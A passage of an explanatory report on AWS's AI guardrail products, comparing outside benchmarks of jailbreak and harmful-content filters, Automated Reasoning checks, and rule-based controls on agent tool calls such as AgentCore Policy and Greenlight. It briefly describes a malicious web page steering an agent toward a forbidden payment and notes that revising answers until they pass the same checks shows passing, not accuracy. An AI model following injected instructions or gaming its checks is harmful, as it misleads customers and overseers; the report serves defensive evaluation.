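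This paper praises Enkrypt's product, and a vendor could easily choose tests that favor its own. Still, Kumar and colleagues used several public datasets and reported the cases where Bedrock did better. The general pattern of strong attack detection and erratic treatment of harmless prompts is more credible than the exact ranking.

The only outside figure here for grounding checks also comes from a competitor. Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.80 for Bedrock at detecting unfaithful answers, against 0.84 for Fiddler's model and 0.74 for Azure. Bedrock also came second to Fiddler on jailbreaks (0.92 against 0.94) and toxic language (0.88 against 0.91). The tests used balanced samples from public datasets.

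An F1 of 0.80 is consistent with AWS's claim to filter over 75% of hallucinated responses, which it was still advertising in 2026, but doesn't confirm it. A check that caught 75% of them would reach that F1 if about 86% of the answers it flagged were really unsupported, but many other combinations of these two rates give the same score. Fiddler's report also appears to be wrong in saying that Bedrock's grounding check offers only low, medium and high thresholds, since customers set a numerical one.

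### What wrong blocks cost when attacks are rare

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the guardrails of three large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own protection for AI systems. The study doesn't name the platforms, so readers can't tell whether Bedrock is one of them. It still helps explain the trade-off, because the team gave all three platforms the same prompts and set every filter to its strictest level.

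The test used 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, so about one prompt in nine was an attack. Suppose instead that a bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which only 100 are attacks. If each platform's input filters kept the same error rates, the results would be:

| | Attacks blocked in the test | Harmless prompts blocked in the test | Attacks blocked at the bank | Harmless messages blocked at the bank |
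|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 53 | 100 |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 91 | 599 |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 93 | 13,087 |

Platform 2 wrongly blocks only 0.6% of harmless messages, but it would still block more than six of them for every attack it stopped. Platform 3 would stop two more attacks than Platform 2 but block about 12,500 more harmless messages. This difference is largely hidden in balanced accuracy, which is 95% for Platform 2 and 90% for Platform 3. A bank therefore has to look at the number of customers affected as well as the percentage.

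The gap between those two platforms also shows that the trade-off depends on the filter's quality. Platform 3 gained almost nothing from its extra wrong blocks, 95 of which were mathematical questions. Such a filter would be a poor choice for a bank because customers ask about interest and repayments.

Unit 42 also measured how much protection the output filters added to the model's own training. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 attacks. The best platform's output filter then stopped 13 of the other 14. That result could be advertised as blocking 93% of the attacks that got past the model, or as blocking only 12% more attacks than the model alone. Even a perfect filter could not have blocked 85% more than this model alone, because only 14 attacks got past the model.

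### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the tests used different settings. Unit 42 chose the strictest settings available, whereas Kang and colleagues used the defaults. A Bedrock content filter at high strength should catch more harmful content than at low strength, but also wrongly block more harmless content, so each score applies only to the configuration tested.

The choice of test items matters at least as much. For example, Bedrock's results on harmless prompts were erratic in the Enkrypt study, and it scored low on misinformation and the EU AI Act in Poly-Guard.

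All of these outside tests date from roughly March to June 2025. AWS introduced the Standard tier on June 24, 2025, so the results almost certainly describe what is now the Classic tier, before any later automatic updates. AWS's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* recommends Standard for most uses, but Classic remains the default, so the results may still be relevant to customers who never switched.

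The improvement that AWS reports for the Standard tier would not by itself close the gaps that Poly-Guard found in Bedrock's performance. AWS reports a 15% gain in recall, which fits its balanced-accuracy figure best if it means 15 percentage points. A gain of that size would raise Bedrock's recall on social-media messaging from 27.9% to about 43%. The real change could be larger or smaller, since AWS measured the gain on different data.

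None of these comparisons covers the Standard tier, a 2026 version of the filters or the new checks that take earlier conversation into account, so it's unknown how well the current product performs on outsiders' data. A customer can partly find out for its own application by testing it. AWS suggests labeling harmless, harmful and borderline examples with the expected result and running them through ApplyGuardrail, which avoids paying for a model's answers. The most useful examples for the bank would be thousands of real customer questions, because a small set of harmless prompts can't reliably distinguish a wrong-block rate of 0.1% from one of 0.6%.

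## What can a company rely on it for?

A bank that offers an AI assistant must answer to regulators for what the assistant tells customers. An and colleagues note that finance, healthcare and legal practices have legal obligations for accuracy and auditability. The bank therefore needs to know how often its assistant is right and be able to reconstruct any answer a customer disputes. Guardrails helps much more with reconstructing answers than with measuring accuracy.

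### What an auditor would see

When a content filter blocks a message, the bank can record which category triggered the block and with what confidence. The record is evidence that the filter was running, but not that it was right to block the message. Harmful messages that the filter missed don't appear as interventions. An auditor might also be unable to reproduce the result a year later, because AWS automatically updates the models behind the filters.

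Automated Reasoning checks leave a better audit trail. Suppose the assistant tells an applicant that a 5% down payment is enough for a mortgage, and the check returns a finding of Invalid. The finding includes the claim in logical form and the rules that contradict it. Each rule has its own ID, according to AWS, and the fidelity report links it to a sentence in the bank's policy. A reviewer can check the reasoning by hand, or run the formulas through a separate theorem prover to confirm the result.

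Even an inconclusive finding gives the reviewer something to examine. A Satisfiable finding comes with a counterexample, such as the park visitor who can afford to enter by buying credits. If the translations disagree, the system returns two of them and a case where they give different results. A loan officer who knows no formal logic can often tell which version the customer meant.

AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* describes these results as "audit-ready". Neither it nor AWS's published customer case studies name an auditor or regulator that has accepted one as evidence. PwC, one of the world's largest audit firms, appears in several of the case studies, but it was building the systems with AWS, not auditing them. A bank should ask its own regulator before relying on a finding as proof of compliance.

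### Requiring a guardrail everywhere

The bank would do better to use AWS's cross-account safeguards, because a control that any team can forget to switch on is weak evidence. An administrator names a guardrail in a policy in the organization's management account, and AWS applies that guardrail to every account the policy covers. The bank can then show an auditor one setting instead of every team's code.

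The central setting covers only calls to Bedrock models. If a team runs a model elsewhere and checks the text with ApplyGuardrail, protection still depends on the team's code. Any response to an Automated Reasoning finding also depends on that code.

### The work that stays with the bank

The bank has to choose the thresholds for its filters, grounding checks and logical checks. The right choices depend on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with an unnecessary refusal, which only the bank can judge.

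Vetting the rules takes more work. Refining the airline's refund policy took several person-hours, and the bank would need people who know its lending policy well. The bank can reuse the vetted rules for every answer it later checks, but An and colleagues still consider the initial effort significant, especially for large documents. When AWS released the checks in August 2025, it said that one build could process up to about 100 pages and that a guardrail could use at most two policy models.

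AWS has tried to reduce this work. The bank can save its tests and rerun them whenever the policy changes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced two automated ways to improve a policy model, one of which starts from the customer's tests. Someone still has to check that the expected answers in those tests are right.

The logical checks are also slow. An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds for each question and answer, because three language models have to translate it. The extra model calls also cost money. PwC Australia's *Operationalising Responsible AI in Education* reports a similar delay of 8 to 13 seconds in a trial, about two-thirds of the total response time. The team worked with AWS specialists to cut this to as little as 1.5 seconds, depending on where the models ran. Customers might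 wait ten seconds for an answer about mortgage eligibility, but few would wait that long for a branch's opening hours.

### Revising answers until they pass

The bank also needs a plan for answers that the checks don't find Valid. In AWS's main test, these included 85% of the correct answers. One option is to have a language model revise the answer, using the finding as feedback. An and colleagues tried this with customer-facing policies from six businesses, after people had helped refine the policy models. The share of answers found Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision.

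Within five rounds, rewriting made 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones Valid, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of those found Impossible. Rewriting an answer can't add a missing variable to the policy model or resolve a conflict between its rules, so these cases often go back to the people who maintain the model.

The same checks guided the revisions and scored the answers, so the rise to 46% shows that the revised answers passed the checks more often, but not that they were more accurate or helpful. An answer can follow from the rules but include so many conditions that it doesn't help an applicant.

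An and colleagues did use other judges in a separate experiment on the dataset from their main test. Up to ten rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 10.5% to 23.6%. A panel of three language-model judges then assessed the final answers, as did another judge using prompts from the FACTS Grounding benchmark. The reported soundness figures, 89.9% for the panel and 93.9% for the other judge, imply that the panel rejected about 43% of the answers the checks had approved and the other judge rejected about 26%.

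Those rejections don't prove that the answers were wrong, because in the main test the panel failed to approve 68% of correct answers and the FACTS judge failed to approve 29%. Better evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document. After revisions guided by Automated Reasoning checks, the checks approved an answer to only one of these questions. The panel approved answers to nine when it guided the revisions instead. This suggests that the logical checks are less likely to approve an unsupported answer, though 14 questions are too few to say how much less likely.

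Revision also multiplies the delay. Three rounds of revision require four checks, which would take 20 to 60 seconds at the speeds reported in the paper, plus the time to write each new answer.

### What customers report

The customer results AWS publishes are mainly about time and effort. The most detailed comes from Amazon's own delivery business, Amazon Logistics, which installs charging points for electric vehicles. According to AWS, an engineer used to spend about eight hours comparing each proposal with regulations and technical specifications, and the new system takes minutes. Claude extracts values such as cable sizes from the proposal, then the logical checks compare them with the rules. Engineers still make the final decision.

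The engineers' judgment matters because the proof covers only the extracted values. If Claude misread a cable size, the solver would check the wrong number. AWS doesn't report how many faulty proposals the system caught or missed, or how that compares with engineers working alone.

AWS also says that Lucid Motors, an electric-car maker, cut its financial forecasting time from weeks to less than a minute, with Automated Reasoning checks testing the results against financial rules. PwC's *Faster forecasts to fuel a data-driven future* (2025) describes the same project without mentioning the checks, and attributes the speed to forecasting tools that PwC built. The checks probably didn't speed up the forecasting, though they may have made the forecasts safer to use.

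For First Education & Technology Group (FETG), which runs an AI learning system, PwC turned a school-safety framework into ten logical rules. AWS reports up to 80% less work setting up rules and 50% less ongoing compliance work. PwC Australia calls these figures "early estimates" from a proof of concept, in which it also measured the delays.

PwC has also used the checks to test how AI systems classify power outages and plan the response. AWS promises better accuracy and faster responses from this work but gives no measurements. *PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* (Likens, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the outage system and tools for reviewing drug marketing and classifying AI applications under the EU AI Act, also without measurements.

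None of these accounts includes a count of the errors that the checks prevented. To get one, Amazon Logistics could have engineers independently review a sample of proposals and compare the mistakes they find with those the system found. Until a customer publishes such a comparison, the case studies are evidence that the checks can fit into a faster process, but they don't establish whether the process makes fewer mistakes.

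### Limiting what an agent does

Checking an assistant's answers isn't enough once the assistant can act. For example, it could refund $5,000 to the wrong account and then truthfully tell the customer that it had done so.

AWS handles actions with a separate control called AgentCore Policy, which checks each tool call before it reaches the tool. An AWS vice president gave VentureBeat the example of a customer-service agent that may grant refunds of up to $100 on its own. AWS says tool calls that go through its gateway are blocked by default, so a company has to write a rule for each kind of call it wants to allow.

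This is an easier problem for logic than checking an answer in English. A refund request already has a named field for the amount, so the control can compare $5,000 with a $100 limit without using a language model to interpret the request. However, the original rule language, Cedar, treats each request separately, so the control could approve 50 refunds of $100 in a row. AWS has since released Dogwood, a language whose rules can take the agent's earlier actions into account, as InfoQ (2026) reported in August.

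### AWS Greenlight

On December 1, 2026, AWS announced a preview of Greenlight, a service for writing and testing such rules (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before approving a change, the company can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked.

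Greenlight then sends the approved rules to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't rewrite them. If a malicious web page causes the agent to attempt a forbidden payment, the gateway can still stop it. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, plans to use Greenlight to check its agents against lenders' policies and record the reason for each decision.

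*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Garman, AWS's chief executive, said in a conference keynote that with automated reasoning there is no way for an agent to break a specified rule. But Frank Dickson, an analyst cited in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that the analysis assumes tools report their results correctly. If an identity check wrongly reports that a customer is verified, the proof won't reveal the mistake. The permission analysis also covers only the gateway that the company specifies, so it can't rule out another route to the same tool.

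Dickson objects more broadly that mathematics can show a rulebook is consistent without showing that it is right. A language model drafts Greenlight's rules, as it does the policy models in Guardrails, and people have to judge whether the rules match what the company wants. According to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers would need their help to put the new tools into practice. That suggests the staff costs won't disappear.

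### One error in a thousand steps

Garman explained the need for Greenlight with an example about small errors adding up. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, he said, it has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps successfully. The exact figure is slightly higher. The chance of getting one step right is 0.999, so the chance of getting all 1,000 right is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

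0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368, or about 37%.

To have a 99% chance of no errors, the agent could make only about one mistake per 100,000 steps. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, which would improve the odds, but they can also build on an early mistake for many steps.

Greenlight prevents errors that would break an approved rule, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to err. If the rules caught 90% of the mistakes in Garman's example, the rate of uncaught errors would fall to 0.01% per step, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one would rise to about 90%. The chance of finishing the task could be lower than that, because a blocked agent still has to find a permitted way to continue.

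Each product addresses a different part of the problem:

| Product | Errors it can help prevent | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-attack filters | Actions prompted by an attacker's instructions | The agent's own mistakes, and attacks the filter misses |
| Automated Reasoning checks | False statements about a written policy | Harmful actions, and errors in translation |
| AgentCore Policy | Tool calls that no rule allows | Mistakes within the rules, and badly written rules |
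| Greenlight | Conflicts and gaps in the rules, as well as calls that break them | Mistakes within the rules, and rules that don't match the company's intentions |

Running Automated Reasoning checks after every step would be impractical for most tasks. At 5 to 15 seconds each, 1,000 checks would add 1.4 to 4.2 hours. A bank could reserve them for the agent's final answer to the customer and use gateway rules for the earlier steps. If the only rule were a $100 refund limit, a $40 refund to the wrong customer would still go through. To stop it, the bank would need accurate payment records and a rule that matches each refund to a payment by the same customer.
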